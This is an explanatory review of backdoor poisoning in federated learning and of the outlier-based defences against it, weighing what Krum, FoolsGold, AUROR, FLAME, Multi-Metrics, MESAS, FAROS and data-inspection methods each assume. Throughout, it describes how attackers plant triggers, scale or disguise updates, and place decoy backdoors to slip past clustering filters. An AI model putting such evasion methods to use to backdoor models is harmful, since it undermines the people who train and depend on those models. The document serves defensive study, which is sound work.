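# Limits of outlier-based defences against backdoors in federated learning

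## Federated learning, backdoors and tests for outliers

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many owners hold and do not want to share. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals, banks or laboratories. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting change, called an update, to a server, which combines the updates into the next shared model. A client can therefore alter the model without anyone inspecting its data, and a dishonest client can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a feature the attacker has chosen. Many proposed defences measure some property of each client's update, compare it across clients and discard updates that differ too much from the rest. How well this can work depends on whether and how malicious updates differ from honest ones.

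McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed federated learning at Google, for use on phones, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). It has since spread to much larger models and to institutions that cannot pool their data. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes how three US nuclear-weapons laboratories jointly trained language models of up to 70 billion parameters, sharing only model weights between sites.

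### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. The server selects some of the available clients and sends them the current model and a training program. Each selected client runs the program on its own data. The server then collects and combines the results, and applies the combined change to the shared model. By the paper's figures, a typical phone deployment involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds. A federation of organisations usually has 2 to 100 clients in total.

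Write $w_t$ for the shared model at round $t$, understood as a long list of numbers (its parameters), and $w_i$ for the model that client $i$ ends up with after local training. The client's update is $u_i = w_i - w_t$. With $m$ clients in the round, the standard rule is to add the average update to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

McMahan and colleagues originally gave clients with more training examples more weight. As Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackFed*, a benchmark for attacks and defences, research on backdoors often uses equal weights instead, because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by lying about the size of its dataset. With the division by $m$, a single update in a round of ten clients moves the shared model only a tenth as far as it would on its own, so an attacker has to account for this dilution.

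The server receives the updates but not the training data, and it cannot watch the training. In many systems it sees only the sum of the updates, because they use a cryptographic method called secure aggregation. Work on outlier detection mostly ignores this obstacle. For example, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues assumes an honest server that can read every update separately but has no clean data of its own.

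Google's phone keyboard, long the standard example of federated learning, now works differently, according to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Phones upload encrypted training examples, and all training takes place inside server hardware whose contents the operator cannot read. The operator has no client updates to compare, so any check on individual contributions would have to be part of the program running inside that hardware.

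### What a backdoor is

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to give a chosen output on inputs that carry the trigger and to behave normally on all others. Researchers measure the first aim by the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the chosen output, and the second by main-task accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a systematic review of backdoors spread over several clients, counts only triggered inputs that do not already belong to the target class, so that correct answers do not inflate the attack success rate. The attacker trains the model for both aims at once, using ordinary examples with the right labels and triggered examples with the wrong ones.

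Ordinary accuracy testing misses backdoors. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier with 20 clients, four of them malicious, on a dataset with 100 categories. With no defence, main-task accuracy was 53.27 per cent and the attack success rate, averaged over six attacks, was 99.32 per cent. When they excluded the four attackers by hand, accuracy was 52.71 per cent and attack success was 0.29 per cent. The compromised model was slightly more accurate, perhaps because the attackers also contributed some clean data, so a server choosing between the two models by accuracy would have picked the compromised one. The server could tell them apart by measuring attack success directly, but it would need to know the trigger.

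Triggers come in several kinds, and the differences affect detection. An artificial trigger is something an attacker adds to the input when the model is used, such as a white square in the corner of a photograph. A semantic trigger is a natural feature of the input, so no one has to tamper with it. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced backdoors to federated learning in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They give the example of a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. They also imagine a more worrying case, in which a road-sign reader takes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Every car running the model would then misread the advertisement with no further effort from the attacker.

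Edge-case backdoors are semantic backdoors on rare inputs. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, define an edge-case set as labelled examples whose inputs each have probability at most $p$ under the normal data distribution, for some small $p$ greater than zero. One of their examples is a classifier that labels pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. They exclude $p = 0$ because inputs outside the distribution are easier to detect than rare ones inside it. Rarity helps the attacker because the server's test set is unlikely to contain the rare inputs, and few honest clients hold correctly labelled examples that would remove the error during training.

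Attackers also differ in what they can control. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples on a client but trains exactly as instructed. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training procedure and can edit the update before sending it. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50 per cent accuracy on the backdoor with model poisoning, compared with 400 with data poisoning alone.

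Much of that advantage came from scaling the update up so that it survived the averaging. *RAB²-DEF* (2024) notes that scaled updates are unusually long, so defenders commonly limit the length of the updates they accept. But an attacker who controls training can also constrain it to keep the update close to an honest one, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues used both methods in the same paper.

### Filtering, limiting and repairing

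A server can defend against backdoors before, while or after it combines the updates. An outlier-based defence identifies updates that look malicious and drops them before the averaging. Robust aggregation limits the influence of any single update without trying to identify malicious ones, for instance by taking the median instead of the average or by shortening every update that exceeds a set length. A removal defence works on the combined model, typically by training it further on a small clean dataset to try to erase any backdoor.

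Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, prefer filtering to limiting because limiting always leaves some of the malicious contribution in the model. However, when filtering wrongly rejects a client, that client's entire contribution is lost. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, group filtering with robust aggregation because both work better the further a malicious update lies from the honest ones. They contrast these with removal, which works best on backdoors that have changed the model only a little. Several well-known systems combine approaches, filtering first and then scaling down the remaining updates.

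Every outlier test has three parts, whether it examines client updates, training examples or a model's internal activity. The *statistic* is a number computed for each item, such as the length of an update (its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries) or the angle it makes with other updates. The *reference group* defines what is normal. For updates, it is usually the other clients in the same round, though it can be past rounds or data that the server trusts. The *cut-off* is how far an item can differ from the reference group before the test flags it. Each part relies on an assumption: that a backdoor changes the statistic, that the reference group is mostly honest, and that honest clients stay within the cut-off.

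Kim and colleagues propose a detector whose statistic is how much a client's model worsens on ten clean images after the server has pushed it to unlearn them. The reference group is the current round, represented by its median. The cut-off is a score of 2.03, which they chose in advance so that only 2 per cent of scores in attack-free runs would exceed it. In their main experiment, the test rejected 95.2 per cent of malicious clients and 1.65 per cent of honest ones.

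That score is relative. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) observes that the spread of clients' scores varies a good deal from round to round, so a fixed limit may sometimes let every client through. Designers therefore tend to divide each client's distance from the middle of the group by a measure of the group's spread.

### A worked example

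Suppose ten clients take part in a round and the server uses the norm (length) of each update as its statistic. Nine clients are honest, and their updates have norms of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The tenth is an attacker who has scaled up a backdoored update to a norm of 5.0.

The obvious test, rejecting any norm more than three standard deviations from the mean, fails here. The ten norms have a mean of 1.49 and a standard deviation of 1.18, so the attacker's norm is 2.97 standard deviations from the mean and passes. A larger norm would also have passed, because an outlier increases the standard deviation used to test it, and none of ten values can be more than three standard deviations from their mean.

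The median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids this. It is the median of the distances from the median:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \mathrm{median}_i\,\bigl|x_i - \mathrm{median}(x)\bigr|$$

The median of the ten norms is 1.15, halfway between 1.1 and 1.2. The distances from it, in order of size, are 0.05 three times, 0.15 three times, 0.25 twice, 0.35 and 3.85, so the MAD is 0.15. With a cut-off of three MADs, the server accepts norms between 0.70 and 1.60, which includes all nine honest clients. The attacker's norm is almost 26 MADs from the median, so the server rejects that update.

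The attacker's 5.0 barely affects the result, because a median depends on the order of the values and hardly at all on how extreme an outlier is. This protection holds only while attackers make up fewer than half of the clients, a condition that *Defending the Edge* (2025) states and most work in the field assumes.

Many authors multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) applies a test of this kind to training labels with a cut-off of 2, which would accept norms from about 0.71 to 1.59 in the present example, practically the same range. The paper justifies the cut-off by saying that a point beyond 2 has over a 95 per cent probability of being an outlier, which gets the statistics backwards. On a bell curve, about 5 per cent of honest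 values lie beyond 2, and the probability that a flagged item is malicious depends on how many attackers there were.

If the attacker instead sends an update of norm 1.4, the median is still 1.15 and the MAD still 0.15, and the update passes because it is no longer than the longest honest one. The test does limit the attack, since after averaging over ten clients the malicious update can shift the model by only 0.14 instead of 0.5. But the test measures only length, and two updates of norm 1.4 can point in entirely different directions, one of which may carry a backdoor.

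A defender can add a second statistic for direction, and more for other properties. Fenaux and colleagues argue that this can never exclude every backdoored update, because any filter or robust rule that lets the model learn at all will also pass a backdoored update that is close enough to the honest ones. However, an update that passes doesn't necessarily implant a backdoor, since one identical to an honest update would pass every test and do no harm.

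Xu and colleagues think an effective backdoor must stand out, at least in direction, because a malicious client has to serve a second task that honest clients do not have. They concede that the lengths of malicious and honest updates are nearly indistinguishable. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) were less confident. They reasoned that an attacker controls both the angle and the length of the update and can make it arbitrarily hard to detect. Their defence, *FLAME*, therefore combines clipping and added noise with a filter designed to catch only the updates with the largest effect.

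## What detectors that compare client updates assume

A server with no clean data of its own has to infer what an honest update looks like from the updates it receives, some of which may come from attackers. Every detector therefore needs a rule for choosing which updates to use as a reference, and each rule depends on a guess about how attackers and honest clients behave. The best-known detectors make different guesses, some of which contradict one another.

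### Krum: honest updates have close neighbours

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed Krum after proving that averaging offers no protection. A single client who knows the other updates can choose its own to make the average any vector it likes. Selecting the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others also fails if attackers work together. All but one of them send distant vectors, which shift the mean of the whole group towards them, and the last one sends that mean. No point has a smaller total squared distance than the mean, so the server selects the last attacker's update.

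Krum gets round the problem by ignoring distant updates. With $n$ clients, of whom at most $f$ are malicious, the score of client $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $u_i$. The server adopts the single update with the lowest score and discards the rest, so Krum has no cut-off in the usual sense.

The formula cannot be computed without a value for $f$, and the proof requires $2f+2<n$. In a round of ten clients, that allows at most three attackers. The proof also requires the honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient $g$ (the direction in which the training error changes fastest), with a small enough spread:

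$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest update from the gradient $g$, and $\eta$ is a factor that grows with the number of attackers. For ten clients and three attackers, $\eta$ is about 9.1, so that typical distance has to be less than about a ninth of the gradient's length. Clients can reduce random variation by computing each update on more examples, but this doesn't help with non-identical data, because the clients' updates are then centred on different points.

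Even when these conditions hold, they guarantee only that training will converge. The chosen update points in roughly the right direction on average, but it can still contain a small component that implants a backdoor.

Most practitioners use a variant, MultiKrum, which averages the $m$ lowest-scoring updates instead of adopting one. It had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. They measure an aggregation rule $F$ by its worst case over all possible updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and all possible sets $S$ of $n-f$ honest clients:

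$$\kappa^{*}(F) = \sup \frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the squared error against the honest average $\bar{x}_S$, and the denominator is the variance among honest clients, so the same guarantee permits a larger error when honest clients differ more. The guarantee also still depends on $f$. For ten clients with two attackers and $m=8$, the bounds put $\kappa^{*}$ between 1.33 and 4.43.

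The lower of those two numbers comes from a one-dimensional example. Six honest clients send updates of 0, two honest clients with unusual data send −1, and two attackers send values just below +1. MultiKrum keeps the attackers and drops the unusual clients because the attackers are slightly closer to the middle. The average of the updates it keeps is about +0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. No distance-based score could do better here, because the attackers' updates are more typical than those of the unusual clients.

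### FoolsGold: attackers resemble one another

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) starts from a case in which a defence cannot assume a limit on the number of attackers, because one person can register any number of fake clients, known as sybils. In its opening experiment, ten honest clients each held images of a single handwritten digit, and two sybils held images of 1 labelled as 7. The final model classified 96.2 per cent of 1s as 7s. Only one honest client had any 1s, so the sybils outnumbered honest clients two to one on that digit, despite being a small minority overall.

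Their defence, FoolsGold, reverses Krum's reasoning and treats close neighbours as a bad sign. Sybils pursue a common goal, so their updates should resemble each other more than the updates of honest clients with different data do. For each client the server adds up all past updates into one vector $H_i$ and computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ (the cosine of the angle) between every pair of these vectors. It counts only the parameters of the final layer that matter most to the output. The client's weight in the average starts as

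$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} c_{ij}$$

The server then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and stretches them towards 0 or 1. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and the most distinctive honest client has a similarity of 0.2 to its closest match. Each sybil starts with a weight of 0.05 and the honest client with 0.8. Rescaling changes these to about 0.06 and 1, and stretching reduces the sybils' weights to 0. An extra step reduces an honest client's similarity to a sybil if the sybil has an even closer match elsewhere, so that the honest client isn't penalised for an accidental likeness.

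FoolsGold needs neither $f$ nor an honest majority, and in one test it blocked an attack by 990 sybils on ten honest clients. It assumes that attackers come in groups and act alike, that honest clients do not, and that each class appears in at least one honest client's data. Its designers acknowledge that a lone attacker shows no such similarity, and FoolsGold performed worst in that case. They recommend combining it with a method that handles a bounded number of attackers and tested it with Multi-Krum, which requires $f$.

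It is less clear how far FoolsGold depends on honest clients being different from one another. Fung and colleagues varied the overlap between clients' data from none to complete and found attack success below 1 per cent throughout. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, FoolsGold stopped the backdoor completely on text from Reddit users, who all write differently, but left attack success at 100 per cent on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes) and on network traffic. The attacks also differed. Fung and colleagues' overlap experiment used attackers who simply mislabelled a class, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used an attack that deliberately keeps its updates near honest ones.

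### AUROR and the pigeonhole argument

Another approach is to sort clients into two groups and reject the smaller one. AUROR (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) does this one parameter at a time. It splits the clients by running k-means, an algorithm that makes each group as compact as possible, on the values they submit for that parameter early in training. If the centres of the two groups are further apart than a limit $\alpha$, AUROR treats the parameter as informative and the smaller group as suspect. It rejects any client that falls in the suspect group for more than half of the informative parameters.

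AUROR identified every attacker in tests on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with 30 clients of whom 10 to 30 per cent were malicious. The attackers relabelled one whole class as another and used no trigger. Such relabelling strongly affects the final layer, which contained all the informative parameters.

The limit $\alpha$ was 0.02 for the digits and 0.0045 for the traffic signs. Shen and colleagues say that it depends on how the training data are distributed, and a server that can't see the data has no obvious way to find it. AUROR also needs attackers to be a minority, but not too small a one. With one attacker among the 30 clients, it caught the attacker on digits, but its detection rate on traffic signs was only 60 per cent. The traffic-sign attack succeeded only 3 per cent of the time in that case, however.

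A deeper objection, from Nguyen and colleagues, is that any method with a fixed number of clusters is vulnerable to an attacker who plants at least as many different backdoors as there are clusters. This follows from the pigeonhole principle. If honest clients form one group and two backdoors form two more, a method with two clusters has to merge two of the three groups. If it merges the honest group with a backdoor, the combined cluster is the larger one, so it passes as honest.

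The principle alone does not determine which groups will merge. The two backdoors might end up together, in which case the server rejects both, so Nguyen and colleagues write only that the attacker can "likely" get a backdoor in among the honest clients. The threat arises because the attacker chooses where the malicious groups lie. Suppose six honest clients are at 0 on a line, two backdoored ones at 1, and two decoys at 10. K-means puts the decoys in one cluster and everyone else in the other, because any other split leaves far more spread inside the clusters. With the backdoors at 4 and 5 instead, it would correctly isolate the honest clients.

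Nguyen and colleagues also criticize two-group methods for always discarding the smaller group, even when nobody is attacking. That is less fair to AUROR, which uses a limit $\alpha$ to avoid treating small differences as suspicious. But it shows how heavily AUROR depends on $\alpha$.

### FLAME: honest clients form one dense group

FLAME, Nguyen and colleagues' own defence, measures the cosine distance between every pair of clients' models, $1-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Scaling a model up does not change this distance. FLAME then runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds regions where points lie close together and labels everything outside them as outliers. HDBSCAN normally determines the number of clusters from the data, but FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to $n/2+1$, so there can be only one cluster and it must contain more than half of the clients. Models with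 different backdoors do not need to form a cluster of their own, because they can all be labelled as outliers.

In a test with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, Nguyen and colleagues divided the attackers among one, two, four or eight backdoors. FLAME accepted no malicious updates, and 95.2 per cent of the updates it rejected were malicious. This is good evidence that defenders can use FLAME without knowing how many backdoors there are.

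The updates that remain go through two further steps. The server computes $S_t$, the median distance of all clients' models from the previous shared model, and shortens any accepted update that is longer than this. It averages the results and adds random noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are parameters borrowed from differential privacy. Rejected clients still count towards the median, so that wrongly rejecting some honest ones does not distort it.

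The filter is meant to reduce how much noise the last step needs to add. On network-traffic data, again with 40 attackers among 100 clients, noise alone removed the backdoor only at a standard deviation of 0.10, and main-task accuracy fell to 54.2 per cent. After filtering and clipping, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 removed the backdoor, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues set a design goal that FLAME should need no prior knowledge of the attack method and make no assumption about whether clients' data are alike. They also concede that some backdoored models will escape detection, because FLAME's filter accepts any that resemble the honest ones. These statements are consistent only because FLAME also uses clipping and noise. When each client's images came largely from a single class, the filter failed to detect the malicious models, but clipping and noise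 still kept attack success at zero. The filter therefore does assume that honest data are alike enough for a majority of clients' models to be similar in angle and form one dense group.

### Combining several measures

Since an attacker can control an update's length or its angle, several detectors check more than one property.

Multi-Metrics, from Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, uses three. Two are lengths of the update: the usual Euclidean norm and the Manhattan norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The third is the cosine similarity between the client's model and the shared model it started from. For each measure the server adds up how far the client's value lies from every other client's, giving three numbers $x'_i$, and combines them into one score:

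$$\delta_i = \sqrt{x_i'^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, x'_i}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variances of the three measures in the current round and their covariances (how they vary together). Dividing by it puts the measures on a common scale and accounts for how they usually rise and fall together. A client can then score high for an unusual combination of values even if no single value is extreme. The server keeps a preset fraction $p$ of the clients, those with the lowest scores.

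Huang and colleagues justify the Manhattan norm with a theorem about models with many parameters. As the number of parameters $d$ grows, the gap between the nearest and farthest points grows faster under Manhattan distance than under Euclidean distance, by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. This argument is weak because, for vectors with independent entries, Manhattan distances themselves are larger by the same factor, so the gap shrinks relative to the distances equally fast under both. Dividing by $\Sigma$ would cancel an advantage of scale anyway. A likelier reason for the Manhattan norm to help is that it differs between two updates with the same Euclidean norm if one concentrates its changes in a few parameters and the other spreads them over many. An attacker who controls only the Euclidean norm may therefore submit an update with an unusual Manhattan norm.

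The experimental evidence for combining the measures is strong. Huang and colleagues tested an edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10, with an attacker who kept the malicious model within a fixed Euclidean distance of the shared one. The attack succeeded 55.10 per cent of the time with no defence and between 54.08 and 66.84 per cent with a single measure, so one measure alone barely helped at best and made the attack more successful at worst. Using all three reduced attack success to 3.06 per cent, with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. Manhattan and cosine together accounted for most of that reduction, lowering attack success to 6.63 per cent.

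Adding another measure can make the defence worse. In the same experiment, combining Manhattan and Euclidean distance gave an attack success rate of 67.35 per cent, higher than with either alone. The server removes a fixed share of clients, so when a measure ranks honest clients as strange, the server removes some of them instead of attackers. Attack success also depended on how the measures were combined. It rose from 3.06 to 62.24 per cent when Huang and colleagues replaced the division by $\Sigma$ with rescaling by the largest value.

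MESAS takes the idea further. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, pass the updates through a cascade of six measures and reject malicious ones along the way. Their argument concerns what an attacker has to optimise. An attacker normally trains on a weighted sum of two goals, one for the backdoor and main task and one for looking normal:

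$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\left(\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2 + \cdots\right)$$

Each measure that the server checks adds another term $L_k$ to the attacker's loss. With one term, the attacker only has to find a suitable weight $\alpha$, but when six terms interact, improving one may worsen another. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that MESAS consistently caught even attackers who balanced several terms at once.

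MESAS also replaces fixed limits with statistical tests of whether the observed values would be unlikely if all clients were honest. It can therefore adjust to the spread of the data and find no attack in a round, which a rule that always removes a fixed share of updates cannot do. The tests still need a limit, but it applies to how improbable a value may be rather than to the value itself.

Xu and colleagues built the detector AlignIns on their view that a backdoor must show in an update's direction. AlignIns checks how well each update agrees with the overall direction of training, and how closely the signs of its most important parameters match the most common signs across clients. It rejects updates whose agreement is unusual. The sign comparison is sound only while honest clients determine the most common signs.

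Adding measures makes a detector's assumption about backdoors safer, but no number of measures guarantees that the assumption holds. In a cascade, an update has to pass every test, so each new test can only shrink the set of acceptable updates. The set can never become empty, because honest updates have to pass. Any honest update satisfies all six of the measures used by Krauß and Dmitrienko, so their description of the measures as impossible to optimise simultaneously cannot be literally true. The conflict is between the measures and the backdoor. A detector that measures only the angle of an update assumes that every effective backdoor changes the angle, while a detector with six measures makes the weaker assumption that every effective backdoor changes at least one of the six.

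The gain also depends on choosing measures that capture different properties of an update. Six measures of length would leave an attacker with about as much freedom as one. Each additional test also increases the share of honest clients rejected. If six independent tests each reject 1 per cent of honest clients, the cascade rejects nearly 6 per cent of them.

### FAROS: a sensitivity that changes each round

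A detector can also handle varied attacks by keeping one measure and changing how sharply it responds. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) modifies an earlier detector, Scope, which exaggerates differences between updates by raising every entry to a fixed power. Squaring entries of 0.9 and 0.1 in a normalised update, for example, gives 0.81 and 0.01, so the larger entry goes from nine times the smaller to 81 times. A backdoor that relies on a few large changes then has more effect on the angle. However, a high power also exaggerates harmless differences between honest clients.

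FAROS sets the power afresh each round. It computes the variance $D_t$ of the clients' cosine distances from their common centre and uses the power

$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-kD_t}$$

When the updates lie close together, $\varphi_t$ is near its maximum and small differences stand out. When they are widely spread, $\varphi_t$ falls towards 1, the value that leaves the updates unchanged. The server then finds the $l$ clients with the smallest total distance to all the others and accepts the $m$ clients closest to the centre of this core group. Scope started from a single client, so a bad choice of that client could skew the whole procedure.

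The adjustment depends on an inference that $D_t$ can't fully support. Hu and colleagues treat a small spread as a sign of a stealthy attack, but a round with similar honest clients and no attackers would also produce one. They acknowledge that a large spread may come from an aggressive attack or from differences in honest clients' data, and FAROS becomes less sensitive in both cases. The server must also choose $\varphi_{\max}$, $k$, $l$ and $m$ in advance, and $m$, the number of clients it accepts, doesn't depend on the spread.

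The evidence is thinner than for the other recent detectors. Hu and colleagues tested three attacks, each with 20 clients per round. For the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, they report an attack success rate of 2.67 per cent in their results table and 4.67 per cent in their text. Both are below Scope's 5.12 per cent, but the discrepancy is nearly as large as the improvement. In a separate run that tested the components one by one, the changing power helped only in combination with the core group. When used alone, it gave an attack success rate of 8.23 per cent, compared with 6.02 per cent for Scope.

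### Four kinds of knowledge

These detectors make assumptions about four things: how many attackers there are, how the attackers' updates deviate, how honest updates are distributed, and where to set the threshold and similar controls.

| Detector | Number of attackers | How malicious updates deviate | How honest updates are distributed | Chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | At most $f$, with $2f+2<n$ | Far from their neighbours | Identically, with a small spread | $f$ |
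| FoolsGold | Any number above one | Alike in direction | Unlike one another | A parameter that controls how sharply weights fall |
| AUROR | A minority, but not too small | In one separate group | Alike on each parameter | Distance limit for each dataset; share of suspect parameters |
| FLAME's filter | Fewer than half | At a different angle | A majority in one dense group | Minimum cluster size |
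| Multi-Metrics | Fewer than half | Unusual in some combination of three measures | Less unusual than the attackers | Fraction of clients to keep |
| MESAS | Fewer than half | Unusual in at least one of six measures | In any way the tests can tell from an attack | Strictness of the tests |
| FAROS | Fewer than half | At an angle to the core group | Around the clients most similar to the rest | Maximum power, decay rate, core size, number to keep |

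Several designers claim that their defences don't need such knowledge. Huang and colleagues write that Multi-Metrics has "no reliance on predefined assumptions over attack settings or data distributions", but their threat model limits attackers to fewer than half of the clients, and the server has to set $p$. If $p$ is too high, some attackers' updates remain; if it is too low, the server discards honest updates every round, even when there is no attack. Krauß and Dmitrienko make no assumption about how data differ between clients, but they do require an honest majority in each round. Nguyen and colleagues also require an honest majority, and their experiments confirm that FLAME fails once attackers outnumber honest clients.

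Bareilles and colleagues show that no aggregation rule, whatever its design, can have a finite $\kappa^{*}$ without an honest majority ($n > 2f$). If half the clients send one update and half send another, a rule that uses only the updates gives the same answer whichever half is honest, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. FoolsGold manages without an honest majority only because it assumes instead that attackers act alike.

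Suppose a round has ten clients, six with nearly identical updates and four with scattered ones. FLAME's filter would keep the six and reject the four, while FoolsGold would cut the weight of the six and keep the four. FLAME's result is correct if the six are phones with similar owners and the four are attackers with separate backdoors, but FoolsGold's is correct if the six are sybils and the four are hospitals with different patients. The operator can't tell which case applies by looking only at the updates, and so has to know something about who the clients are.

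A defence can reasonably claim to need no knowledge of the attack if this means that the server needn't know the trigger, the training method or the number of backdoors. FLAME and Multi-Metrics come close to that and improve on AUROR, which needs a new distance limit for each dataset. The weakest point is often in the last column of the table. In a simulation, researchers know which clients are malicious and can see whether a setting works. An operator could calibrate on past rounds only if those rounds had no attackers and honest clients keep behaving as they did then.

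## What inspecting training data assumes

If an operator could see the training data, it would not have to infer from updates what the clients had trained on. An operator normally has this access when one organisation collects all its data in one place, and researchers have developed several ways to find poisoned examples in that setting. These methods also depend on assumptions about attackers, and they can fail even with full access to the data. The problem still looks easier than judging updates, because the poisoned examples are in the dataset with the trigger visible on them.

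### Activation clustering

A backdoored network can give two images the same label for different reasons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) builds a defence on this observation. One of its examples is a traffic-sign classifier whose training data include stop signs with a sticky note, labelled as speed limits. The network recognises real speed-limit signs by their usual features, but it puts the altered stop signs in that class because it detects a stop sign and a note. This difference should show in the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for each input.

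The method first trains a network on the untrusted data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. For each label, it then compresses the activations to a few dimensions and splits the examples into two groups with k-means, the algorithm that AUROR applies to clients. K-means always produces two groups, even when the data is clean, so the defender needs a further test to tell whether one group is malicious.

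Chen and colleagues suggest three such tests. The simplest compares the sizes of the groups. In their experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, while poisoned examples almost always ended up in a group of their own. A group is therefore suspect if it is smaller than the largest share an attacker could have poisoned, which the defender has to know. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. Based on three datasets, they recommend a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The last test retrains the network without the suspect group and then uses it to classify that group. If the network classifies most of the "speed limits" as stop signs, the group is probably poisoned. This test takes the most computation, and it works only if the poisoned examples have the wrong labels.

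### Spectral signatures and SPECTRE

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start from a network trained on the untrusted data, but they give each example a score instead of sorting examples into groups. Let $h_i$ be the representation of example $i$, meaning its list of activations in one of the later layers, and let $\bar h$ be the average representation of all examples with the same label. The defender finds the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most (the top singular direction) and computes

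$$\tau_i = \bigl((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

The defender then removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. This works if the poisoned examples are far enough from the clean ones to determine which direction has the most variation. Tran and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the mean representations of clean and poisoned examples, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If 5 per cent of a class is poisoned, the means must be about 11 standard deviations apart. At 1 per cent the required distance is about 24. A smaller group has to be further away because it contributes less to the total variation.

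On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 poisoned images were enough to make the network misclassify over 90 per cent of triggered inputs. After the algorithm removed suspect images and the network was retrained, the misclassification rate was within 1 percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The defender must supply an upper bound on the number of poisoned images, and the algorithm removes one and a half times that number from every class, because it does not know which class the attacker targeted. With a bound of 250, it discards 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

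The test is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a paper on cleansing federated models of backdoors, describes a version without the square, which flags only examples whose projection lies well above the mean. This simplification is risky because a singular direction has no natural sign, so the poisoned examples are as likely to lie far below the mean as far above it.

A more serious weakness is that the direction with the most variation may be unrelated to the attack. Suppose clean representations have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the class is poisoned and lies 8 units from the clean mean along the second coordinate. The poison raises the variance of that coordinate from 1 to about 4, but the variance of the first is 100. The test therefore uses the first coordinate and removes clean images, even though the poisoned ones are eight standard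 deviations from the clean mean along the second.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that this is common in practice. When an attacker had inserted between 64 and 256 images with a one-pixel trigger into CIFAR-10, the spectral test could even make the backdoor stronger, because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. Their defence, SPECTRE, estimates the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of the clean examples using methods that tolerate some contamination, and rescales every representation:

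$$\tilde h_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h_i - \hat\mu)$$

This step, called whitening, makes clean data vary equally in all directions. In the example above, both coordinates of the clean data would then have a variance of 1, so the poisoned coordinate would stand out with its variance of about 4. An attacker can spread a trigger's effect over several directions, so SPECTRE scores examples by combining their total length with their projection on the leading directions.

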